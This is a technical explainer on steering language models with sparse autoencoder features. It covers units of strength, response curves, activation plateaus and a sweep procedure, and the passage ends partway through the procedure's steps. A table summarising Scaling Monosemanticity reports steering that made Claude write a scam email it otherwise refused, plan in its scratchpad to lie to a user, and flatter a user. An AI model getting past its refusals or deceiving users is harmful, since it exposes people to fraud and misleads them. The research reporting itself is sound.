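# How strongly to steer a model with a sparse autoencoder feature, and whether equal changes have equal effects

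## Choosing the unit in which a change is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of features. Each feature contributes its activation, a number that varies from token to token, multiplied by its decoder direction, a fixed vector. Steering with a feature means changing its activation, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream, the running state that every layer reads from and adds to. Two people who each raise a feature's activation by 5 may affect a model very differently, because the arithmetic of an SAE doesn't fix how large an activation of 5 is.

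### The rescaling argument

Write the SAE's reconstruction of a state x as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Now multiply one feature's activation by k and divide its decoder direction by k. The product stays the same, and so does the reconstruction of every possible state. A real network can do this. The activation comes from an encoder, in the simplest design fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + βᵢ), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiply wᵢ and βᵢ by a positive k, and the encoder outputs activations k times as large. There are endlessly many SAEs that agree on every reconstruction and disagree about how active the feature is.

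An SAE at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer open model from Meta, has a feature for the Eiffel Tower. The feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data is 4.77, and the residual norm at that layer (the length of the residual stream vector) is about 15. If the decoder direction has length 1, adding it with a steering strength α of 8 moves the state a distance of 8. Rescaling the feature with k = 10 raises the maximum activation to 47.7 and shortens the direction to 0.1, so the same strength moves the state only 0.8, even though the model and what the feature represents have not changed.

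Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, ran into the same freedom when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model from Anthropic. An SAE of this kind learns to use few features at a time because the training loss includes a penalty on activations. With a penalty on fᵢ alone, the network could cheat: shrink the activations, lengthen the decoder directions, and pay less for an identical reconstruction. They therefore weighted each activation by the length of its direction:

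L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ ]

The product fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ does not change under rescaling. Templeton and colleagues defined it as the feature's activation and used the unit vector dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's direction. Under that convention, adding any feature's direction at the same α moves the state the same distance. Experiments are needed to determine whether moves of the same distance have equal effects.

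The scale of x itself can also vary. Before training their SAEs, Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's states by a single number, chosen so that the average squared norm equals D, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A typical state then has a norm near √D, whatever its original length. Llama 3.1 8B has D = 4,096, so under the same treatment a typical state at layer 15 would have a norm of about 64 instead of 15, and the push of 8 would be recorded as 34. Anyone who copies a coefficient from one SAE to another has to check this factor as well as the length of the decoder direction.

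The number also means different things for adding and clamping. Adding shifts the activation by α whatever its starting value, while clamping sets it to a value c, which moves the state by c − fᵢ(x), a distance that depends on the token. On a token where the Eiffel Tower feature is inactive, clamping it to 8 and adding 8 have the same effect. On a token where the feature is already at its maximum of 4.8, clamping to 8 moves the state by only 3.2, while adding 8 takes the activation to 12.8.

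### Raw coefficients and multiples of the maximum

The simplest unit is the raw coefficient α, which Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can steer open models, uses for steering strength. If feature directions have unit length, equal coefficients move the model's activations the same distance for every feature. However, the coefficient does not show whether that distance is large for a particular feature or for the layer.

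Expressing a change as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation shows how large it is relative to the feature's normal range. The Eiffel Tower feature illustrates how much the measured size of a change can depend on the unit. The last column below gives the angle by which steering rotates the model's state, assuming the decoder direction is perpendicular to that state.

| Strength α | Multiple of the maximum (4.77) | Fraction of the residual norm (about 15) | Angle |
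|---|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | 1 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.53 | 28° |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 36° |
| 24 | 5 | 1.6 | 58° |
| 48 | 10 | 3.2 | 73° |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is the best-known work to set clamp values as multiples of a feature's largest activation over the SAE's training data. At every token position, its steering procedure splits the state into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, clamps one feature in the reconstruction, and adds the error back unchanged. The paper's demonstrations use a wider range of values than the "5 to 10 times the maximum" that people sometimes quote as its practice.

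| Clamp value (× maximum) | Feature | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself |
| 10 | Golden Gate Bridge | Identified itself as the bridge |
| 10 | Scam emails | Wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write |
| 5 | Transit infrastructure | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| 5 | Addition | Read a function that multiplies as one that adds |
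| 5 | Unsafe code | Wrote a buffer overflow and left memory unfreed |
| 5 | Gender bias awareness | Completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns |
| 5 | Sycophantic praise | Praised a user for "inventing" an old proverb |
| 5 | Secrecy | Planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| 3 | Code error | Invented an error message for correct code |
| 2 | Internal conflict | Admitted that it could not forget a word |
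| −2 | AI assistant | Described itself as a person |
| −5 | Code error | Gave the output that buggy code would have had without the bug |

Each of these is a single setting that worked, and the paper does not present any of them as the smallest that would have, so they cannot be used to rank features by sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues do report that the steering strength needed varies by feature. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and report that at around ±100 the model produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

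Every value in the table lies outside the feature's natural range of 0 to 1. A ReLU never outputs a negative activation, so a negative clamp subtracts the decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside this range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together.

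In Llama, 5 to 10 times the maximum means strengths of 24 to 48 for the Eiffel Tower feature, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the whole residual norm, which turns the output into gibberish. The feature begins to change Llama's answers clearly at strengths of about 7 to 9, so the low end of the real range fits much better: twice the maximum is 9.5, or 0.64 of the norm. Ten times the maximum may have worked in Sonnet because the feature's maximum was a smaller fraction of the residual norm there. For the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama, that fraction is 0.32. If the Golden Gate feature's maximum were only 5 percent of Sonnet's norm, 10 times the maximum would be half the norm, close to the strengths that work in Llama. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, so outsiders lack the D they would need to check this. A larger model may also stay coherent under stronger steering. Either way, the multiple alone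 doesn't show whether the two models were steered with similar strength.

### Why the maximum is a fragile statistic

A feature's maximum activation depends on a single token, the most extreme one in the corpus, so processing more text can only raise it or leave it unchanged. How fast it rises depends on the tail of the distribution. If the tail is exponential, the expected maximum is about 14.4 times the scale of the tail after a million active tokens and about 21.3 times after a billion. A steering strength defined as five times the maximum would then grow by almost half, with no change in the model or the SAE. A single unusual document can also raise the maximum this much.

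The bias also differs between features. Suppose two features have the same distribution of activations when they fire, with an exponential tail, but one fires on one token in a hundred and the other on one in ten million. A corpus of a billion tokens yields ten million examples of the common feature and a hundred of the rare one. The common feature's expected maximum is then more than three times the rare one's, so steering both by the same multiple of their maximum would push the common feature more than three times as far. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million features, roughly 65 percent of features did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. Each of those features has a maximum of zero on that sample, so any multiple of it is also zero.

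A feature's maximum activation also depends on the text used to measure it. The data for the Sonnet SAEs contained none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogues on which Anthropic finetunes the model, but the steering experiments used prompts in that format. A feature such as the one for AI assistants, which fires robustly on these dialogues, could well have a different maximum there. The clamp at −2 times the maximum uses the value measured on the SAE data.

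A feature's maximum activation is also a poor guide to its ordinary activation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly a thousand activating texts matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. Strong activations of the Golden Gate feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weak ones included other landmarks and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum site GreaterWrong, notes that the median text on which the feature is active is rated "irrelevant" to the bridge. Someone who steers at 10 times the maximum is multiplying a value that the feature hardly ever reaches.

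A high percentile of the non-zero activations, such as the 99th, would keep most of the maximum's advantages and stabilize as the corpus grows. Later methods that calibrate by the mean activation use an even more typical value.

### What Anthropic's steering factor probably means

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of the same model with "steering factors" from −20 to 20, and much of what researchers know about steering a production model comes from it. The post doesn't give the unit of these factors, but it refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the method. This suggests that the factors are multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

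An example in the supplementary material strengthens the reading that the factor is a multiple of the feature's maximum. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows the gender bias awareness feature at factor 5 on a prompt that asks the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Sonnet answers with "she" and remarks that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The earlier paper shows a feature with the same identification number at 5 times its maximum on the same prompt, and the reply is close to a paraphrase of this one. If the factor were a raw coefficient, the two settings would match only if the feature's maximum were about 1.

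It is good evidence, though not proof, because different strengths can produce similar sentences. The post describes adding a constant in the direction of the feature, while the paper describes clamping. The difference matters most at factor 0, where adding zero leaves the model unchanged but clamping to zero switches the feature off wherever it was active. Durmus and colleagues treat factor 0 as the baseline, which fits either addition or clamping on prompts where the feature is inactive anyway. The published text supports little more than the conclusion that the factors are multiples of the maximum and were probably added.

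### The strongest feature on the prompt

A different unit goes by almost the same name. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, worked with Google's open Gemma 2 models and changed the activation aᵢ of the chosen feature to

ãᵢ = aᵢ + s · a_max

They describe the procedure as similar to that of Templeton and colleagues. But they define a_max by running the beginning of a prompt through the model, encoding the state with the SAE, and recording "the max-activating feature". Read literally, this makes a_max the largest activation of any feature on the current prompt, rather than the steered feature's own maximum over a corpus. They do not specify which token positions the maximum covers. The wording may be loose, so it is worth checking the released code before reproducing the numbers.

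If the wording is right, a given factor s pushes every feature equally far on the same prompt, provided the decoder directions have length 1, so it behaves like a raw coefficient for comparisons between features. It needs no corpus, and it gives a usable scale even to a feature that almost never fires. But α now changes with the prompt. If the strongest feature has an activation of 6 on one prompt and 12 on another, a factor of 2 adds 12 in the first case and 24 in the second, which for the Eiffel Tower feature would be 0.8 and 1.6 times the norm. If some feature fires strongly on nearly all text, it sets the scale for every other feature.

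A factor of 10 in Arad and colleagues' work is therefore not the same quantity as a 10 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They searched factors from 0.2 to 20 in their main experiments and from 0.4 to 100 on a benchmark of steering methods. Without the a_max of each prompt, we can't tell whether steering at 100 was comparable in size to steering Sonnet at the similar-looking value that produced nonsense.

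Steering methods also differ in whether they add the SAE's reconstruction error back, which no choice of unit captures. In the equations of Arad and colleagues, the model continues from the SAE's modified reconstruction without the error term, so the state moves by the full length of the reconstruction error even at s = 0. A stated α describes the whole intervention only when the error is added back. The error can be substantial. The Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the model's states, and an SAE that leaves 35 percent unexplained has a typical error of about 0.59 times the spread of the states around their mean. Gemma's SAEs may do better or worse.

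### Standard deviations

None of the experiments above divides the change by the feature's standard deviation, as a statistician might. That unit is odd for sparse features because it depends on how often the feature fires as well as how strongly. If a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, always at the value a, its standard deviation over all tokens is a√(p(1−p)).

Suppose the Eiffel Tower feature has a value of 2.4, half its maximum, whenever it fires. If it fired on one token in a hundred, its standard deviation would be 0.24, and a strength of 8 would equal 33 standard deviations. If it fired on one token in ten thousand, which seems likelier for a single monument, the same strength would equal more than 300. A change of a given number of standard deviations is therefore much smaller for rare features than for common ones, relative to their active values. Computing the standard deviation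 over only the active tokens removes this dependence on frequency, but the result then measures how much the feature varies when active, and would be zero for a feature that always fires at the same value. Reports that use this unit have to state which tokens they included.

### Residual norm and depth

Dividing α by the residual norm gives the size of the change relative to the state being changed. This ratio matters because, in Llama and most other current models, each layer normalises the residual stream before using it, dividing out its length. The layer therefore receives something close to a pure direction, and the effect of an added vector depends on how far it turns the state.

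If the decoder direction is again at right angles to the state, a push of size α on a state of norm R leaves the normalised vector with a component of R/√(R² + α²) along the original state. At strength 8 and norm 15, that component is 0.88, so the layers above still receive most of the original state. At strength 48, ten times the feature's maximum, it is 0.30, and the steering vector dominates what the model had computed about the prompt.

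The norm of the residual stream varies with depth because each layer adds its output to the stream. Measured on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, the norm in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct grows roughly linearly and is close to the layer number. A strength of 8 is therefore 2.7 times the norm at layer 3, 1.1 times at layer 7, about half at layer 15 and 0.3 times at layer 27. It turns the state by 69° at layer 3 and by 17° at layer 27. A researcher who tests one raw coefficient at all depths and concludes that early layers are fragile and late layers are hard to steer may have measured little more than the growth of the norm.

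The stream's norm grows with depth as later layers add their own outputs, so a steering vector also becomes a smaller fraction of the norm after it is added. Unless later layers amplify or cancel it, a vector that is 0.53 of the norm at layer 15 is about 0.27 of the norm by layer 30. The fraction therefore describes the intervention only at the layer where it is added, and vectors added at the same fraction but at different layers have different numbers of layers left to act on them.

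A fraction of the norm is an ambiguous unit because norms differ between tokens. "Half the norm" can mean half of an average norm, which adds the same vector everywhere, or half of each token's own norm, which turns every state through about the same angle. An average taken from one short literary passage also may not hold for chat prompts. Finally, the fraction doesn't account for how strongly a feature normally fires. A change of 0.53 of the norm is beyond the Eiffel Tower feature's natural range but might be well within the range of a feature that fires more strongly.

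### Which unit to use

The best unit for comparing features at one layer is the raw coefficient with unit-length decoder directions, or equally the fraction of the average norm, which differs only by a constant factor. Multiples of each feature's maximum are a poor basis for this comparison because they produce pushes of different sizes. At twice its maximum, a feature in the same layer with a maximum of 20 would receive a push of 40, while the Eiffel Tower feature receives 9.5, and it might look four times as powerful for that reason alone.

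For comparisons between layers or models, the change should be measured as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, because raw coefficients and multiples of a feature's maximum activation aren't comparable when activations differ in scale.

Keeping a feature within the values it takes on real text requires a limit based on its own activations. The limit can be their maximum or, better, a high percentile, reported with the corpus used to measure it. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the limit is an activation of 4.77, so if the feature is inactive, steering can add at most 0.32 of the layer's average norm. Steering strengths of 8 and 11 both exceed this limit. Readers can convert between these units if a paper reports α, the feature's maximum activation and the average norm at the layer.

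## How behaviour responds as the strength rises

A response curve plots a measured behaviour, such as the share of answers that mention a topic, against steering strength, α. Behaviour doesn't rise in proportion to α, so one or two tests aren't enough to predict the effect of other strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) showed why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, where they derived the curves for a simplified language model and compared them with measurements on real ones. They made their steering vectors by contrasting two sets of texts and left SAE features to future work.

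### A language model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers. For each context, meaning the text so far, it stores a vector h that training can set freely. A matrix turns h into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the probabilities match the frequencies in the training data exactly.

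A concept in this model is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give an example with nine tokens in three concepts: lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from a single concept, but the next token can come from any concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. They acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

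The steering vector is a difference of means: the average h over contexts that express the target concept, minus the average h over contexts that don't. Everything before the softmax is linear, so adding α times this vector changes the score of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share and the softmax ignores. M(z), the token's log-odds, is

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over target contexts − average of log p(z | c) over the other contexts

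It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Steering multiplies each probability by e^{αM(z)} and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′) e^{αM(z′)}

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "Eiffel", "Paris" and "dog", where "Eiffel" and "Paris" form the target concept. Suppose their probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 after texts about Paris, and 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 after texts about dogs. The log-odds are then log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4 for "Eiffel", log(0.60/0.09) = 1.9 for "Paris" and log(0.10/0.90) = −2.2 for "dog". Steering a text about dogs towards Paris gives these probabilities:

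| Strength α | "Eiffel" | "Paris" | "dog" | Target concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 1.5 | 0.509 | 0.480 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.307 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.090 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 |

At strength 1, the model predicts the next token as if the text had been about Paris. Stronger steering exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of text beyond anything in the training data. The probability of "Paris" peaks at 0.60 near strength 0.98, then falls as the probability of "Eiffel" rises, and returns to its starting value at strength 3.

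The slope of each token's curve explains the peak:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − current average of M)

The average weights each token's log-odds by its steered probability. A token gains probability while its log-odds exceed this average and loses probability once the average passes them. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average keeps rising, from −1.8 in the unsteered dog text towards 3.4. As a result, the tokens with the highest log-odds gain probability throughout, those with the lowest lose it throughout, and the rest gain it at first and then lose it.

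Off-target tokens peak earlier because their log-odds are lower. If the vocabulary also contained "the", equally likely after both kinds of text, its log-odds would be zero. In the dog text, its probability would rise at first, because the average log-odds is negative, then start to fall at a strength of about 0.5, while the probability of "Paris" was still rising. At some strengths, therefore, the target tokens are gaining probability relative to the rest, but the probability is not yet concentrated on a single word. Where each token peaks also depends on the context, so the best strength can differ between prompts.

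### The S-shaped curve of a concept

The last column of the table adds up the target tokens, and it has no peak. It climbs by 39 percentage points over the first half unit of strength, 41 over the next, 9 over the third and 1 over the fourth. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the target concept's probability F always rises with α, and they derived its shape from the odds F/(1 − F):

d/dα log(F/(1 − F)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

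If the right-hand side were constant, the logarithm of the odds would be a straight line and F would be an exact logistic curve, the standard S-shape. In the example, the right-hand side grows only from 4.2 to 5.6, so the curve is close to logistic. In general, the right-hand side can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest log-odds in the vocabulary.

Among other concepts, one whose tokens all have lower log-odds than the rest of the vocabulary becomes steadily less likely as the strength rises. A concept that includes neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest can become more likely for a while, but its probability tends to zero under strong steering in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this limit but contradict it in their written description, where they say the probability returns to its unsteered value. An earlier theory by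 Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead predicts that off-target concepts stay constant. It assumes that the directions of different concepts are at right angles, which is not true of real concepts with overlapping representations.

### The cost to prediction

Steering also changes how well the model predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy measures this as the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse prediction. Near zero strength, the increase is

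ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ Σ_j π_j Var_j(M(Z)) α²

where π_j is the share of context j in the training data and Var_j(M(Z)) is the variance of the log-odds when a token Z is drawn from the unsteered predictions for that context. There is no term proportional to α because perfect training has already put the model at the minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero.

In the example, the variance is 1.64 for dog texts and 2.35 for Paris texts. If both are equally common, the cross-entropy rises by about 1.0 × α², which is 0.01 at strength 0.1 and 0.04 at strength 0.2. The target concept responds faster. At strength 0.1, its probability in a dog text has already risen from 10 to 14.5 percent, so weak steering adds little loss relative to its effect on the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the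 concept most present while keeping the loss within a fixed limit.

The conclusion that steering necessarily degrades overall performance depends on assuming that the model is perfectly trained. A real model is not exactly at a minimum of its training loss, so a small push in the right direction could slightly improve its predictions. Steering could also improve performance on a narrow task even if it makes the model worse at predicting general text.

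### Why the prompt stops mattering

Real transformers differ from the simplified model at large strengths because they normalise the residual stream. If a vector v enters at some layer, the final state is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered state at that layer and R(α) is the sum of what the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually αv outweighs everything else, and after the final normalisation only its direction remains. The next-token probabilities then depend on v alone, whatever the prompt was. The proof holds for any fixed vector, so this result also applies to an SAE's decoder direction.

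The prompt loses influence as steering turns the model's state away from its original direction. A push of strength α at right angles to a state of norm R turns it by arctan(α/R), so each further unit of strength turns it less. At layer 15 of Llama, the first eight units turn the state by 28°, but the eight between 40 and 48 turn it by only 3° more, to a total of 73°.

Even a push of 48 doesn't fully reach the limit, because the later layers' contribution isn't negligible beside it. Llama's norm reaches about 31 near the end, so in an ordinary run the later layers add something like 27 if their contribution is at right angles to the existing state. At the limit, every position has the same prediction, so when a single token holds most of the probability, the model produces the endless repetition that Templeton and colleagues saw at extreme clamp values.

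The cross-entropy levels off too, because the predictions stop changing. In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, it would keep rising roughly in proportion to α.

### How well the curves fit real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying, sycophancy, coding and mathematics. For each concept, they used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts that expressed it. The main comparison set was 500 texts that the model under test generated from an empty prompt. The steering vector was the difference between the average residual streams for the two sets.

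The individual tokens mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Of the eight most likely tokens at strength 200, most had risen in probability and then fallen, while a few kept rising. They included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, and "thieves" and "truth" for lying. The strength of 200 multiplies a vector that doesn't have length 1, so it isn't comparable with the Llama figures above. The plots are also weak evidence that off-target tokens peak earlier, because choosing tokens by their probability at 200 favours those related to the vector. When steering was applied at an intermediate layer, the tokens that came to dominate generally weren't those with the most extreme log-odds, so the simplified model explains why peaks occur but doesn't predict which tokens will dominate.

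Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text matched the prediction more closely. In every model, it formed a U-shape around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

The S-shape was less reliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Their appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves from early layers were erratic, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and "lying" gave less regular curves than "joy". In some cases the concept faded over a range of strengths because punctuation had become the most likely next token.

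The judge caused some of the failures. For "evil" in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt with counterexamples removed most of this false rise. That prompt was written after the unexpected curve appeared, so the improvement is stronger evidence that the judge affects the results than that the theory is correct. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model used as the judge gave unreliable ones.

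The original judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so answers at the top of an S-curve can be incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used automated evaluators to score trait expression, coherence and relevance separately. As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, trait expression rose to a peak at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly those involving format and style, benefited from stronger steering. The different scoring rules probably explain much of the disagreement, since strongly steered text can still contain the right words when it no longer expresses the trait in any useful way.

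*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both the rise and the decline with one formula. The log-odds of a preferred answer are roughly linear in steering strength, which also produces the logistic curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. A second factor shrinks the effect as the state leaves the region of activations the model normally produces. The preference can therefore collapse at large strengths, whereas in the simplified model the target concept's probability only approaches 1.

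### Plateaus and stable regions

Other work has found that models hardly respond to small pushes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the state at an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping its norm constant. For states from real text, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. There was no such plateau for artificial random states. At norm 15, a perpendicular push would need a strength of 12.6 to turn the state by 40°, but the 40° figure comes from GPT-2 and may not apply to Llama.

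Heimersheim and Mendel tested the idea that models correct errors. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so each active feature leaks slightly into others. The model has to suppress this leakage to compute reliably.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the state after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's state to another's. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "… was in", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. For near-synonymous endings such as "mist" and "dust", it changed almost steadily. They concluded that the residual stream divides into stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning. The jumps became steeper in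 larger models and as training progressed, and models with random weights showed almost no jumps. The output changed more gradually when they intervened after layer 7 than after layer 1, though a clear jump remained.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became gradually flatter and jumps sharper as the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement increased. Freezing the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention made little difference. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without normalisation, so normalisation isn't needed for the flat stretch at small strengths, although it explains why curves flatten at very large ones.

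*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later tested six models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The main one was Gemma 2 9B, although Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception to their stable regions. The paper measured the rotation needed to leave the plateau along single directions and along mixtures of two. If a model treats feature directions specially, a mixture should need a larger rotation than either direction alone.

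They summarised this with an exponent that equals 2 when the model doesn't treat mixtures specially. It averaged 2.42 for difference-of-means directions, 2.28 for the most active SAE features and 2.03 for random directions. The effect for SAE features is consistent but small. Under their formula, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive features needs a rotation whose sine is about 4 percent larger at an exponent of 2.28 than at 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus might reflect a general robustness acquired in training instead of error correction.

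### Whether a plateau fits a smooth curve

A low starting probability explains part of the apparent conflict. In the three-token example, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 4.4 per unit of strength. At that rate, a concept that began at a probability of one in ten thousand would still be below 1 percent at strength 1, then reach 50 percent near 2.1 and 95 percent near 2.8. Someone who only counted mentions of the concept would see nothing and then a sudden change, even though the underlying curve was smooth.

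This doesn't explain the plateaus inside the model. Janiak and colleagues measured distances between states before the softmax, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured them before the last layer. In the simplified model, such a distance grows in proportion to α because there are no later layers to counteract the change. The plateau results conflict with this linear assumption.

The concept's probability can still follow an S-shape if the strength that reaches the output is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. The probability would then rise later and more abruptly than the simplified model predicts, and cross-entropy would at first increase more slowly than α². *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers direct evidence that later layers counteract an injected vector. After an injection, the part of the disturbance that lay along the injected vector decayed exponentially from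 layer to layer. Growth of the residual stream can't explain this decay, because the measurement doesn't divide by the norm.

The choice of layer also matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took most of their illustrative curves from middle layers, which have fewer layers after them to sharpen the jump. The erratic curves came from early layers, and plateaus may be part of the reason.

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. If the model switches to the target concept at strength 5 on one prompt, 6 on another and 8 on a third, each prompt's curve is a step, but the average climbs gradually. The published concept curves average over twelve prompts, so they could look smooth even if the behaviour changed suddenly on every prompt.

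### Evidence from SAE features

The evidence is mixed on whether these results carry over from difference-of-means vectors to SAE features. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, a preliminary research update, compared both kinds in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Difference-of-means vectors left the plateau at much smaller rotations than SAE features, which usually behaved like random directions. In a comment, one author added that when they steered Qwen from English to Mandarin, the output began to change at about the same rotation as the internal state. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at roughly 80 percent near 20°. If SAE features have longer plateaus, they would need stronger steering before behaviour changed at all.

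This doesn't contradict the exponent of 2.28 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, because the exponent compares features with their mixtures and doesn't measure how far the model has to be pushed. All of these experiments steered at early layers, where plateaus are most pronounced. Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the effects of feature directions also varied with the sparsity of the SAE. Their improved baseline made Heimersheim less confident in his earlier finding that directions between real states are unusually sensitive.

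*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports smooth responses to SAE-based steering at layer 16. It measures how far the distribution of SAE activations in the steered model diverges from that in a reference dataset. As the coefficient changed, this divergence followed a roughly parabolic curve at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, with its minimum at similar coefficients in each layer. The divergence is computed from internal activations, so the text could still change abruptly where the curve is smooth. Steering a single token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next step, so steering has to be repeated throughout generation.

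Strengthening and weakening a feature by the same amount can have effects of different sizes. Lindsey (2024) found that removing an SAE feature changed a model's performance significantly more than doubling its activation, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). Both changes move the model's state by the same distance, so a feature's effect when switched off is a poor guide to its effect when amplified.

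Some behaviours may stop increasing as the steering strength rises, even while the text remains coherent. The protocol in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests one feature at a range of coefficients, checks coherence at each and classifies the response as monotonic, a breakdown or a "mode switch", in which the behaviour reverses direction while the text still makes sense. Testing at a single strength can't distinguish these cases. First-order estimates of a feature's effect rely on the slope at zero, so they can't reveal a jump that lies beyond a plateau.

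## Finding a usable strength for one feature

A feature's usable range consists of the strengths at which the intended behaviour appears and the text stays coherent. Researchers find it by trying a series of strengths and scoring the output, because the general shape of a response curve is not enough to predict where a particular feature's range begins and ends.

The range of usable strengths can be narrow, and it can depend on the prompt. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 and asked it "Who are you?" At a strength of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11, but 8 had no obvious effect except a possible leaning towards French food and culture. Anyone who tested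 only one of these prompts would have picked a strength that fails on the other.

### The sweep, step by step

The procedure below follows Louapre's in outline, with a few additions that guard against noise.

1. Measure the average residual norm at the steered layer and test strengths from zero up to that norm, using a decoder direction of length 1.
2. Fix the prompts, the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the sampling settings. Set aside a second group of prompts.
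3. Generate several answers to each prompt at every strength.
4. Score each answer separately for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.
5. Flag repetitive text automatically.
6. Choose the strength by a rule written down before the results come in.
7. Run the chosen strength on the prompts set aside, and compare it with the unsteered model and with a model that simply receives an instruction to show the behaviour.

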